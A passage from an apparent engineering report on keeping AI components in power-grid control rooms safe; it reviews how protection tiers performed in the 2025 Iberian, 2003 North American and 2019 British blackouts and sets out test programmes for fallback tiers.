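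Even complete records would contain little evidence about rare conditions. Suppose a planning tool runs every evening for a year and never produces a dangerous plan. If the evenings were independent, its owner could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.8% of its plans are dangerous. But if only five of those evenings came before storms, the same calculation would give an upper limit of 45% for stormy conditions.

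A remedial action scheme that never operates in ten years presents a similar problem. It could have acted by mistake at any time in those years, so the owner can be 95% confident that it does so less than once every three years on average. But if the event it guards against never happened, those years provide no evidence that it would act when needed.

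## What blackout investigations show about the tiers

A large disturbance can put nearly every tier to use within minutes, and investigators then publish what each one did. Three official investigations are especially useful here, covering the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025, the North American blackout of 14 August 2003 and the British disturbance of 9 August 2019. None attributes the event to AI, but they show how conventional tiers failed or fell short, and an AI component in a control room would depend on the same tiers.

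| Tier | Iberia, 2025 | North America, 2003 | Great Britain, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Blind to voltage inside some generators' local networks | Alarms stopped without notice; state estimator unusable | Worked |
| Operator switching | Late: staff connected reactors by hand | Absent: operators didn't know they needed it | No time |
| Redispatch and reserves | Late: the chosen gas plant needed 90 minutes to start | Absent, for the same reason | Acted, but too small for the combined loss |
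| Protection | Some plants tripped too early; relays shielded France and Morocco | Tripped an overloaded line as if it had a short circuit | Small generators disconnected needlessly |
| Automatic load shedding | Acted as designed, but for a different fault | No trigger for a local overload | Stopped the fall, with less relief than planned |
| Operator-ordered load shedding | No time | Absent when it could have helped | Not needed |

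### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal cut off power to more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators. The panel published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's briefing on the findings, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), calls it Europe's first blackout caused by overvoltage.

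Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth to build magnetic and electric fields and does no useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Power lines absorb reactive power when heavily loaded and supply it when lightly loaded, so voltage tends to rise when flows fall. The usual remedy is to connect a shunt reactor, a large coil at a substation that absorbs reactive power.

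The sequence below combines ENTSO-E's times with details from two other accounts. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the final report. *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) is by Red Eléctrica, which runs the Spanish grid and so has an interest in how others judge its conduct.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power and voltage oscillate about 0.6 times a second. Operators reconnect lines and cut exports to France. They also disconnect reactors, because voltage has dipped. |
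| 12:19–12:22 | A slower oscillation begins. Operators reconnect more lines and cut exports again. |
| 12:22 | Voltage starts to rise. Operators begin reconnecting reactors and then request a gas plant. |
| 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants start to reduce output, by about 500 MW in total. Voltage rises at many substations. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, which disconnects 355 MW of generation. |
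| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW trips near Badajoz. |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW trips across several provinces. |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and the peninsula loses synchronism with the rest of Europe. Automatic load shedding acts over the next few seconds. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are now all open. |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France trips, and the grid collapses. |

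Each trip made the next one more likely. When the Granada transformer tripped, the plants behind it stopped absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power, flows on the transmission lines fell, and the voltage nearby rose from just under 418 kilovolts to 424. Red Eléctrica counts the successive failures as separate contingencies, up to "N-12". The failures were not independent, so this count makes the event look much less likely than it was. A grid that is secure against any single loss can still fail when one loss causes the next.

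### Why the milder tiers came too late

The measures against the oscillations worked, but they raised the voltage by reducing the flow on power lines. Reconnecting lines spread the flow more thinly, and lower exports reduced it further. The way operators cut exports made the voltage rise worse. According to Red Eléctrica, the balancing system treats the whole country as a single point and picks the cheapest offers. These came mainly from solar plants in the south, far from the French border, so flows fell on many lines at once. The solar plants also absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they absorbed less as their output fell.

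An AI's recommendation to make the same redispatch would have passed an ordinary security check, because voltages were still within limits. In the Simplex architecture's terms, the state was admissible but may not have been recoverable. To detect the difference, a check would also need to measure how much reactive power operators can still absorb and how long they need to absorb it. Power Magazine reports that, in the panel's simulations, larger reactive margins could have prevented the cascade.

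Two measures to control voltage were still incomplete when the grid collapsed. Operators had selected a gas plant to help, but it needed an hour and a half to start and was scheduled for 14:00. Shunt reactors were available sooner, but staff had to switch them manually. According to ENTSO-E, operators had connected about 58% of reactor capacity at 12:32 and had no time to connect the rest. Only 19 seconds passed between the trip near Granada and the first trip near Badajoz.

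Operators had a reason not to connect every reactor in the ten minutes after 12:22. They had just seen voltages as low as 375 kilovolts, and if a third oscillation had caused another drop, the connected reactors would have pushed voltage lower still. An automatic controller avoids much of this risk because it can connect a reactor within seconds and disconnect it again if voltage falls. The panel recommends automatic control of the reactors.

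The official voltage limit would have been a poor trigger for such a controller. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts, while the rules required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. Some plants' relays were set lower than the rules allowed. The Granada transformer tripped with less than 418 kilovolts on the transmission side. Red Eléctrica infers that the voltage was higher on the plants' side because the transformer had not adjusted to the rise. A trigger therefore has to be set below the voltage at which equipment actually disconnects, and owners can find that voltage only by checking the relays. The panel also recommends keeping Spain's network between 380 and 420 kilovolts, the range used elsewhere in Europe.

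An escalation rule that waits for a violation to persist for a long time would also have failed. According to an extract from the final report in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026), a legal blog's post, Europe's incident scale records a high-voltage violation only after more than 30 seconds. Spain's voltage was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds before it collapsed, so it never met the criterion. The scale only classifies incidents for reporting, but an escalation rule with the same 30-second threshold would not have acted on the overvoltage before the blackout.

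*The Iberian Blackout* (2025), a technical analysis, traces the cascade to overvoltage at collector substations, which gather the output of several plants. Transmission operators had no measurements from these substations and almost no view of rooftop solar panels, some of which disconnected as voltage rose. The owner of an AI adviser should therefore list the places where neither the AI nor its security check has measurements, and keep larger margins near them.

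Operators had switched the direct-current link with France to constant power to damp the first oscillation. The emergency setting outlasted that purpose, and the link kept exporting 1,000 megawatts while Spain was running short of power. The setting had no condition that would end it if frequency fell. An AI fallback that freezes a plant's output or a line's flow needs such a condition too.

### Whether load shedding raised the voltage

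Disconnecting customers can raise voltage, because their equipment stops absorbing reactive power and the lines that supplied them carry less power. Red Eléctrica concludes that this happened on 28 April and extended the voltage problem from the south to the northern half of the country. Bialek (2026) agrees in a Cambridge working paper, *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, that the load shedding tended to increase voltage. The Spanish government's inquiry found only that load shedding may have contributed to the surge, according to Enlit, an energy-industry publication. ENTSO-E's simplified diagram of causes lists the loss of reactive absorption by loads and generators among the last steps of the cascade.

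The direction of the effect is therefore well supported, but its size is much less certain. Red Eléctrica reports that relays disconnected about 2,000 megawatts of pumps at pumped-storage plants at 49.5 hertz, another 588 megawatts at 49.3 hertz, and about 1,400 megawatts of industrial customers on the transmission grid starting at 49 hertz. The total is nearly 4,000 megawatts, excluding customers on distribution networks, where Red Eléctrica says it lacks the information to assess the shedding. In its account of these steps, Red Eléctrica does not state how many kilovolts each one added.

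The nearest measured comparison is the Granada trip, when voltage rose by about 6 kilovolts after the loss of 355 megawatts of generation. It isn't a reliable guide to the effect of the load shedding, because it affected one area, whereas the relays disconnected customers all over the country while more generators were tripping. Voltage readings from before and after the load shedding would combine its effect with that of the generator trips. To separate them, engineers would have to simulate the last five seconds with and without the load shedding.

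The relays had reason to shed load, because by then the peninsula was short of generation and its frequency would otherwise have fallen faster. But high voltage had caused the shortage, and it kept disconnecting generators. When the alternating-current lines from France opened, the peninsula also lost that import, which had peaked at about 4,600 megawatts. The panel found that the defence plans had worked as designed but could not stop a fast cascade caused by overvoltage. In its simulations, more inertia did not prevent the loss of synchronism either.

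The panel wants defence plans to detect and respond to rapid voltage changes before the standard measures fail. A rule layered over AI should probably leave the under-frequency relays unchanged and add a separate voltage trigger that connects reactors automatically. When load shedding is at an operator's discretion, such as to relieve an overloaded line, the rule should require checking the voltage first. If voltage is already high, operators could connect reactors before disconnecting any customers, or disconnect customers in an area where voltage is lower.

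### The claim that AI failed in the Iberian grid

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI*, use the Iberian blackout as an example of AI failure. They write that the grid had "extensive AI integration" and that AI systems for forecasting and stability support gave no early warning.

The investigators' findings don't attribute the Iberian blackout to AI. ENTSO-E's simplified diagram of causes includes voltage control, manual reactors, line loading and generator disconnections, but no AI component. Red Eléctrica mentions control-centre algorithms that identified small oscillations from high-speed measurements, but doesn't describe the algorithms as AI or report that they failed.

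Xiao and colleagues give no source for the sentence about AI integration. For the blackout in general, they cite an article on its effects on Portugal's health service, a general article on blackouts and a market-research note from the following week. For their claim that the grid's data poorly represented rare disturbances, they cite a paper from 2022, three years before the blackout. They also say the trigger was the loss of about 15,000 megawatts within five seconds, but in ENTSO-E's sequence the cascade began with trips of 355, 727 and 928 megawatts over about 20 seconds.

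Spanish operators may well have used machine learning in their forecasts, as operators elsewhere do. But these findings don't link any such tool to the blackout, so the event is not evidence about how AI performs in a control room.

### North America, 2003: silent alarms and a failed estimator

In the Iberian blackout, the decisive tiers had to act within seconds. Operators in Ohio had more than an hour to respond on the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, but they didn't know anything was wrong, according to the 2004 final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force.

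FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, lost the alarm function in its control room at 14:14, and its operators did not notice. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of its 345-kilovolt lines touched overgrown trees and tripped. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. At 16:05:57 a fourth line, Sammis–Star, tripped because its relays measured high current and low voltage, a combination that resembles a short circuit. Within about seven minutes, the cascade spread through parts of eight US states and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost power.

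Other people had information that FirstEnergy's operators lacked. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility phoned to ask about a line that had briefly tripped, but FirstEnergy had received no alarm. Its computer staff knew that the alarm servers had failed and restarted one at 15:08, but did not check with the operators that alarms were working again. A once-a-minute test signal would have exposed the failure by about 14:15, some 50 minutes before the first of the three lines tripped. A rule could also require operators to check the reading with a substation before dismissing a phone call that contradicts their screens.

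The regional coordinator, MISO, should have been able to catch what FirstEnergy missed. Its state estimator combined thousands of measurements into a consistent picture of the grid for its contingency analysis to use. From 12:15 the estimator produced no usable results because it had the wrong status for a line. An analyst corrected the status but forgot to switch the automatic five-minute runs back on. Staff noticed at about 14:40, but the estimator failed again because its data did not show that another line had tripped. It returned to normal service at 16:04, two minutes before the Sammis–Star line tripped.

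This failure matters for AI advice because a security check depends on the same kind of estimate. A rule that only requires the AI's recommendation to pass the check doesn't cover cases where the check gives no result. It is safest to treat a missing or outdated result as a rejection. Operators should then fall back on a plan they approved when the check last worked, with extra margin for anything that has changed since. The analyst's mistake also shows why a tool needs its own condition for returning to service. MISO's repair was correct, but the estimator wasn't back in service until its automatic runs had resumed, which a second person could have checked in five minutes.

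The flows on the three lines might have passed even a working check, because all three lines tripped while loaded below their ratings. Those ratings were based on the assumption that nothing was growing too close to the wires. Software that uses the same ratings can't detect when that assumption is wrong, so the fallback arrangements still have to include inspections of the equipment itself.

The task force estimated that the load-shedding tier could still have prevented the wider blackout if about 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron had been disconnected before the Sammis–Star line tripped. Operators had 24 minutes to do this after the third line tripped. Under-frequency relays could not shed the load automatically because frequency stayed close to normal while local lines were overloading. A city that depends on a few lines therefore needs a trigger based on local voltage or line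 loading, with its own meters, in addition to the frequency relays.

### Great Britain, 2019: less relief than the plan assumed

The British disturbance is the most encouraging of the three, because the last tier stopped it. National Grid ESO, which then operated the grid, published a technical report on the event in September 2019, and the regulator Ofgem published its own findings in January 2020.

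Lightning struck a transmission line north of London at 16:52. Almost immediately, the Hornsea offshore wind farm lost 737 megawatts of output and a steam turbine at the Little Barford gas plant lost another 244. Small generators on local networks disconnected about 500 more because the disturbance falsely triggered their relays. The operator was holding about 1,000 megawatts of reserve to cover the largest single loss it expected, but the combined losses had reached 1,481. Frequency had begun to recover when a gas turbine at Little Barford also tripped. Frequency then fell to 48.8 hertz, which triggered the first stage of load shedding.

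Its designers intended that stage to disconnect about 5% of demand, or about 1,450 of the roughly 29,000 megawatts in use at the time. Local network companies disconnected roughly 900 megawatts, which cut off about 1.1 million customers. But Ofgem reported that the transmission grid gained only about 350 megawatts of relief, about a quarter of the intended amount.

Small generators probably explain most of the gap between 900 and 350. Some were on the circuits that the relays disconnected, and others tripped by themselves as frequency fell. Suppose a circuit serves 10 megawatts of demand and its solar generators are producing 6. Disconnecting it relieves the grid by only 4 megawatts. If the solar generators are producing 12, the circuit is exporting 2 megawatts, and disconnecting it deepens the shortage. The Iberian panel found the same weakness and suggests blocking the relays on any circuit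 that is exporting.

Frequency returned to 50 hertz within about five minutes, and everyone had power again by 17:37. After a larger loss, the missing 1,100 megawatts could have been decisive. An AI or conventional program that forecasts the effect of load shedding should therefore use the latest measured flow on each circuit, because a fixed percentage from a planning study may be years out of date. The escalation rule should also compare the actual relief with the forecast after each step and have the next block ready in case the relief falls short.

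Some trains of a newer type shut down when the supply frequency dropped below 49 hertz. Drivers could restart some of them, but others had to wait for a technician, so passengers were stranded long after the grid had recovered. The trains' protection had a clear trigger, but on the trains that needed a technician, nobody on board had the authority to reset it. Whoever must approve an AI component's return to service should therefore be within reach at night and during a storm.

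### What case reports leave out

Even a very long investigation can fail to find the cause of an important step in a blackout. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it could not explain some generator trips because the owners had no fault recordings. The panel also struggled to put events in order because some clocks were not synchronised accurately enough. For the first trip near Badajoz, the recorded voltage was 435.4 kilovolts, just above the Spanish limit. But Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* notes that the loss of the plant may already have influenced that reading. The cause and effect were a fraction of a second apart, so the reading can't establish whether the high voltage caused the trip or resulted from it.

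Warnings look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. pv magazine's *An uncomfortable truth* (2026) lists abnormal voltage swings in Spain on 31 January, 22 April and 24 April, and again from about 9:00 on the day of the blackout. Red Eléctrica maintains that at noon there was no sign of what would follow. An alarm that responded to all these swings would have sounded on at least four days, only one of which had a blackout. Probably fewer than one in four such alarms would be followed by a blackout, because EPRI, a US electricity research institute, describes overvoltage in Spain as a persistent problem that had often disconnected plants and customers. An alarm this unreliable would justify scheduling another voltage-controlling plant for the day, but not disconnecting anyone.

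The most serious gap in the investigations is emergencies that never became blackouts. European rules require an expert panel only for the two highest classes of incident, and there is usually no public report when redispatch or a reactor ends a problem early. If automatic load shedding stopped nine emergencies out of ten and investigators reported in full only on the tenth, a reader of the reports would conclude that load shedding always fails. The British case is a partial exception. Load shedding succeeded there and was still investigated, but it cut off a million people.

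Three events can therefore show that a kind of failure is possible, but not how common it is or which tier deserves the most money. Better evidence would have to come from days without blackouts. The Iberian panel recommends that operators check the cause of every unexpected generator trip, even when nothing else happens. If Spanish operators had done this routinely, they might have found the incorrectly set relays one at a time.

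## Testing the fallback tiers

Real emergencies are too rare to show how reliable a fallback is, so most of the evidence has to come from deliberate tests. Manufacturers test conventional relays against common standards such as IEC 60255, and outside bodies assess the results before utilities install the relays. According to *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2026), protection that uses machine learning has no widely adopted equivalent to this procedure. Owners therefore have to put together their own test programme. It makes sense to start with the cheapest tests, and CISA and its partners recommend a similar order, from simple test rigs through realistic equipment to live use.

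### Reviewing the rule for gaps

Reviewers can find errors before anyone builds a simulation by checking what the rule requires under different combinations of conditions. The hypothetical escalation table for line B, which can carry 1,000 MVA continuously and 1,200 MVA for 15 minutes, has at least three gaps.

- **The clock:** Suppose the flow drops to 990 MVA at minute 9 and climbs back to 1,010 at minute 12. The table doesn't specify whether operators have 3 minutes left or a new 15. The line is still hot, so they should assume 3.
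- **The return of customers:** Load shedding aims for a flow of 980, but customers get their power back only after 10 minutes below 950. In the worked example a gas turbine made up the difference. Without it, those customers could have stayed disconnected indefinitely. An order to shed load should therefore come with a plan for further relief.
- **Stuck meters:** The table covers missing readings, but a faulty meter can also keep repeating its last value. If both meters stick at 780 just before line A trips, the overload alarm stays silent. The AI, redispatch and ordered load shedding all rely on those meters. The automatic generator trip has its own relays, but it acts only above 1,200, so a flow of 1,120 could outlast the 15-minute rating. Sending the relays' readings to the control room would close this gap.

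A program can make the review more thorough. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, and the program can list every one that leads to no action or to two conflicting actions. But a review can't show whether a threshold is right or whether the equipment will do what the rule requires.

### A test matrix

The matrix below pairs the AI's possible failures with grid conditions and gives a pass criterion for each combination. An owner would replace line B's numbers with local ones.

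| AI failure | Quiet day | Line B at 1,120 MVA | Storm, with lines and meters out | Frequency falling within seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control run) | The AI stays in use | The operator can confirm sound advice by minute 3 | The AI stays in use if its inputs pass their checks | Relays shed the planned amount of load |
| Silent | The conventional program takes over by the next cycle | The operator has a redispatch plan to confirm by minute 3 | The same, with a backup reading for each lost meter | Relays act without waiting for the AI |
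| Late | Software discards the answer at its deadline | An answer after minute 3 does not interrupt redispatch | Software discards answers older than the latest line trip | Late commands cannot reconnect load or lower plant output |
| Infeasible | The security check rejects it and logs the reason | The check rejects it in time for redispatch | A check that cannot finish counts as a rejection | Local controls at each plant refuse the command |
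| Plausible but harmful | The check finds that the plan uses up the evening reserve | The check finds the overload on line C | The check rejects plans that the next likely outage would defeat | The AI cannot block or delay the relays |
| Fed bad data | A second measurement exposes the error before anyone acts | The overload alarm sounds within 30 seconds, even with both main meters stuck | Every tier that uses the suspect input changes source; missing data alone sheds no load | Relays act on their own measurements |

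Control runs are easy to forget, but without them a fallback that triggers constantly would pass every other test. Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a related limit in *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems*. All 9,022 of their simulated episodes contain a fault, so the data can't show how often a detector would react wrongly to harmless events such as switching on a transformer.

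Their results also show why an average score is a poor pass criterion. They compared three learned fault detectors on a 90-kilovolt line, and all three scored above 0.999 out of 1 on a common measure of how well a detector separates faults from normal conditions. When the researchers set each detector to give about one false signal per 1,000 readings, the best missed 0.007% of readings during a developed fault and the worst missed 1.99%, about 280 times as many.

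Counting false signals per reading rather than per episode can also hide a problem. After a fault had cleared, the three detectors gave false signals in only 0.12–0.16% of readings. But each episode contains hundreds of overlapping readings, and 11–17% of episodes had at least one false signal. An operator would care about the per-episode rate, because one false signal can be enough to trip a line or sound an alarm.

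Pass criteria also need to cover every limit on the grid, including those the AI isn't trying to correct. *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes tests of learned controllers with operating data from the East China Grid. Three controllers solved every frequency problem and would have passed a test that measured only frequency, but they left 68, 86 and 16 cases with power flows above their limits.

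### Simulated faults, replays and worst cases

Simulation is the only practical way to run every cell of the matrix many times. One published test included a learned controller and its fallback together. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control (HADREC)* (2023) describes a scheme that switches between learned and rule-based emergency control. The team tested it on a 2,000-bus model of the Texas grid (a bus is a connection point in a grid model), using 110 base cases that included 20 extreme faults, and then on a 20,000-bus model of a real grid. The laboratory reports that the Texas tests showed the scheme could meet its design objectives.

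*Real-Time Control of Sustainable Data Centers* (2026) tests its controller on a separate simulator rather than on the simplified model the controller uses for planning. The simulator includes nonlinear effects that model leaves out. *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (2024) goes further by training voltage controllers on deliberately flawed grid models and testing them on accurate ones. The controllers still kept voltage within safe levels, but this result covers only the kinds of error the researchers introduced.

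Simulations should also test the moves between tiers. To test for repeated switching, an engineer can make the flow on line B swing between 940 and 1,020. If each swing takes four minutes, the fallback starts once and stays on, because the flow never spends 10 minutes below 950. The test also needs slower swings. If the flow spends 12 minutes below 950 on each swing, it meets the time requirement, and only the requirement for a favourable forecast could stop the system from leaving and re-entering the fallback every time.

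Two tiers can also correct the same problem twice. Suppose the loss of line A leaves line B at 1,190 MVA, and the operator orders 480 MW of redispatch to bring it down to 950. Before the plants respond, rising demand lifts the flow to 1,205, and the automatic scheme trips its generator, which takes 100 MVA off the line. If the plants still carry out the original order, the flow falls to 865 and they have shifted 170 MW more than necessary. This mainly wastes fuel, but the same mistake between two load-shedding tiers would cut off customers needlessly. The redispatch program passes the test if it recalculates after every automatic action.

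A test of the return to normal should continue until alarms and scheduled calculations are running again and staff have removed every temporary setting. Testers should closely check the AI's first recommendation after it meets its return condition, because the model may still be using the plant outputs it last ordered rather than the current ones.

Replaying past disturbances, such as the Iberian overvoltage or the 2003 alarm failure, adds events that engineers might not have thought to simulate. The recordings work well for testing alarms but are less useful for testing control actions, because recorded voltages don't respond to what the new system does. Once the system acts differently from the operators at the time, a simulator has to calculate what happens next. Engineers should also leave the replayed events out of the AI's training data.

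In a worst-case search, software looks for the mildest combination of problems that defeats the rule. Dai and colleagues would make this part of the design, treating nature or an attacker as an opponent that tries to maximise the loss. Combinations matter because a fallback may survive each problem separately but fail when they occur together. In the earlier time-budget example, clearing a 60 MW overload takes 13 of the 15 minutes available. It takes 14.5 minutes if the operator responds 90 seconds late, and 14.1 if the plants respond 10% more slowly. With both delays it takes 15.6 minutes, which is over the limit. A search can find such cases efficiently, but it doesn't show how often they will happen, and finding none doesn't prove that there are none.

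### Real equipment on a simulated grid

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect real controllers or relays to a simulator that runs in real time. This can reveal slow communication links, wrong settings and incompatible messages, which an ordinary simulation usually leaves out. *OptiQU* (2026) describes a project that tests voltage control this way in a laboratory before field use. Real solar inverters, chargers and batteries exchange power with a simulated grid through an amplifier, and the team also emulates the communication links.

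Published trials of AI under this name often include less hardware than readers might expect. Saber, Refae and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-Based Supervisory Measurement Integrity Validation Layer for Cyber-Resilient AC/DC Protection*, tested a neural network that must confirm a fault before a relay may trip, which is meant to stop attackers from tripping lines with false measurements. In ordinary simulation, the version for an alternating-current line approved 99.5% of real faults and blocked 98.3% of attacks.

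Saber and colleagues then measured a delay of about 1.2 milliseconds on a real-time simulator, but both the relay's logic and the neural network ran inside that simulator. The delay may also be an underestimate, because the 1.2 milliseconds may cover only the calculation. In the ordinary simulation, the network used 10 milliseconds of readings centred on the moment the relay detects a problem, so it would need to wait about 5 milliseconds for the later half. A trial with a physical relay could show the actual delay. It should also include stopping the neural network during a real fault to see whether the relay still trips.

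*SafePowerGraph-HIL* (Ma, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2025) tested a neural network that estimates the state of a small nine-bus grid but doesn't control it. On data from the type of software that produced its training data, its normalised squared error for voltages and angles was 0.00062. On data from a real-time simulator, the error was 2.06, more than 3,000 times as large. Further training on the simulator's data reduced it only to 1.79. A gap this large may mean that the software and the simulator differ in something basic, such as the reference point for angles. Owners need to find any such mismatch before they rely on the estimates.

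None of these three trials combined an AI adviser, its conventional fallback and physical relays. Even a trial that did would use a model of the grid, and *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (2025) points out that such tests reveal little about disturbances that the model represents badly.

### How many successful trials are enough

Suppose an owner wants to claim that a fallback fails less than once per 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the system needs it. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be 0.999ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

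0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

The owner therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials. Hardware tests run in real time, so 3,000 overloads of 15 minutes each would take 31 days of continuous testing.

National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* describes a five-day trial in London in December 2025, in which software from Emerald AI controlled the power use of 96 processors in a data centre. The software received more than 200 simulated grid events and reached the requested power level every time, with cuts of up to 40%. Two hundred successes support a claim of fewer than about 1.5 failures per 100 demands, which is encouraging for a first trial, but an operator relying on the cut to protect a power line would want stronger evidence.

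The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. All the London events involved one site in one week, so they couldn't reveal a fault that appears only in summer or after a software update. Similarly, if an owner simulates 100 small variations of each of 30 storms, the 3,000 runs may provide little more evidence than 30 independent runs, and 30 successes rule out only failure rates above about 10%.

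### Shadow mode, drills and staged release

Running the AI in shadow mode, with its advice hidden from operators, exposes it to missing values, odd maintenance layouts and other problems that simulators tend to leave out. Engineers can run the security check on each recommendation and count how often the fallback would have taken over and how many alarms operators would have received. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) warn in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* that operators may switch off a tool that gives false alarms. They add that a new control-room tool can take many years to deploy, partly because of the testing.

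Shadow mode can't show what would have happened if operators had followed the model's advice, because the grid responds only to what they did. It also produces little evidence about emergencies, because perhaps only a handful of the recommendations a model makes in a year follow the loss of an important line. None of the trials described here ran an AI controller in shadow mode, though owners may do so without publishing the results.

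Operator drills test the people the rule relies on and the authority it gives them. Organisers can withdraw the AI halfway through a task or have a supervisor not answer the phone. The drill should continue through the return to normal, since staff may practise that part least. Cassiadoro and colleagues note that some high-impact tasks are so rare that a person may never perform them in a career. A drill may be an operator's only experience of those tasks. However, participants usually know they are in a drill and probably respond faster than they would to an unexpected event at 3 a.m.

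In a staged release, the owner gives the AI more authority step by step. Swissgrid (2026), which runs Switzerland's transmission grid, describes how its Optimizer went from giving advice to acting automatically. The tool chooses and activates control energy, the reserve power that corrects imbalances between supply and demand. Operators were sceptical of the first version and hardly used it, so Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to help increase its use. Between January and May 2025, the company put a fully automatic version into service, and operators still review the results regularly.

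Swissgrid's experience shows that staged release is difficult when nobody uses the tool, because there is then no evidence for the next stage. Having interns use the tool helps, but doesn't show how an experienced operator would react to bad advice. Swissgrid's account gives no error rates and no threshold for returning to manual activation. Owners should set both before the first stage, along with a cap on how much power the AI may activate. Dai and colleagues would expand an AI's authority only when every safety property has a measurable signal, a planned response and a named person responsible for escalation.

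### Hidden faults and periodic tests

A fallback can break without anyone noticing, because it does nothing on most days. Suppose hidden faults arise in a device at a rate of 0.02 a year, or one in 50 years on average. A fault is equally likely to appear at any time between two tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval:

share of time unavailable ≈ fault rate × test interval / 2

The North American standard for remedial action schemes normally allows up to six years between tests. At that interval, the device is unavailable for 0.02 × 6 / 2 = 6% of the time, compared with 1% with yearly tests.

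This assumes that every test finds every fault and that repairs are immediate. If a test checks the relay but not the breaker it controls, it might miss a fifth of the faults. Those would accumulate, so over 20 years the device would be unavailable nearly 5% of the time on average, even with yearly tests. Tests can also cause faults. If staff forget to switch the device back on after one test in 100, and nobody notices until the next test, this adds about one percentage point to the time it is unavailable, regardless of how often they test. A second person should therefore confirm that the device is back in service.

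### When two tiers fail together

Two tiers that each fail 1% of the time would fail together once in 10,000 demands if their failures were independent (0.01 × 0.01). If a tenth of each tier's failures come from a shared cause, the result is very different:

0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.00108, or about once in 900 demands

The shared cause accounts for almost all of these failures. Adding a third tier with the same weakness would lower the failure rate only to about once in 1,000. Halving the share of common failures would lower it to about once in 1,700, so making two tiers more independent can reduce failures more than adding another tier.

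| Shared cause | How it can disable several tiers | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The AI, the security check and redispatch all use one wrong reading | Freeze or shift the reading |
| Network model | Every calculation leaves out the same switch or uses the same wrong rating | Change one rating or breaker position in the simulated grid only |
| Communications | One failed link stops both measurements and commands | Disconnect the link during an overload |
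| Vendor | One faulty update or expired licence stops several products | Stop all of that vendor's products at once |
| Power supply or clock | Servers stop, or messages arrive with the wrong time | Cut the supply; shift the clock by a minute |
| Maintenance staff | One person enters the same wrong setting everywhere | Have someone else recalculate the settings |

Cassiadoro and colleagues describe a real failure in which a busbar coupler split a European substation in two. Power shifted to other lines and overloaded several of them, and the grid broke into two islands within 20 seconds. Engineers had neglected this kind of event because their study models did not represent the breakers inside substations. If an AI and a security check both used such a model, both would miss it.

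Counting joint failures is a slow way to find weaknesses that fallback tiers share. Showing with 95% confidence that two tiers fail together less than once in 10,000 demands would take about 30,000 trials without a joint failure. Deliberately breaking each shared part takes far fewer trials and shows which tiers depend on it.

### What to test again after a change

| Change | Repeat | Earlier results that may stand |
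|---|---|---|
| Retrained AI model | Simulated matrix, replays, worst-case search, shadow mode | Tests of relays and the conventional fallback, if the AI's messages and timing are the same |
| New threshold or waiting time | Rule review, simulations on both sides of the threshold, repeated-switching tests | Tests of equipment whose settings stayed the same |
| New line, power plant or rating | Checks of every tier's network model, time budgets, worst-case search, forecasts of load-shedding relief | Tests of communication links |
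| New relay software or communication link | Hardware tests, timing, tests of shared causes | Tests of the AI's accuracy |
| New staff or procedures | Operator drills | Equipment tests |

A retrained model can behave differently even in conditions the old one handled well, so its count of successful trials goes back to zero. If an owner retrains every month, a 31-day hardware test would not finish before the next version arrived. Basing the reliability claim on the fallback and the switching logic, as the proofs of safe switching do, is more practical because those parts change less often. Each new model then needs the automated simulations and a period in shadow mode, which can show whether it would trigger the fallback more often than the last version.

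When the grid changes, every copy of the network model has to be updated. Cassiadoro and colleagues explain that engineers often set operating limits using one model while control rooms check those limits using another. An analysis of the 2011 blackout in Arizona and southern California found that differences between the models can produce conflicting results. After adding a line, an owner should simulate the same outage in both models and investigate any disagreement before restoring the AI's authority.

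Maintenance sometimes changes the network for only a day, which leaves no time for a full test programme. The owner can instead run a few automated tests the evening before, covering the altered network and the most likely next outages. If the AI fails any of them, operators can plan to work without it that day. Engineers should keep the previous version of the model ready in case an update goes wrong. If the grid has changed since that version was last used, it needs the same tests as a new one.
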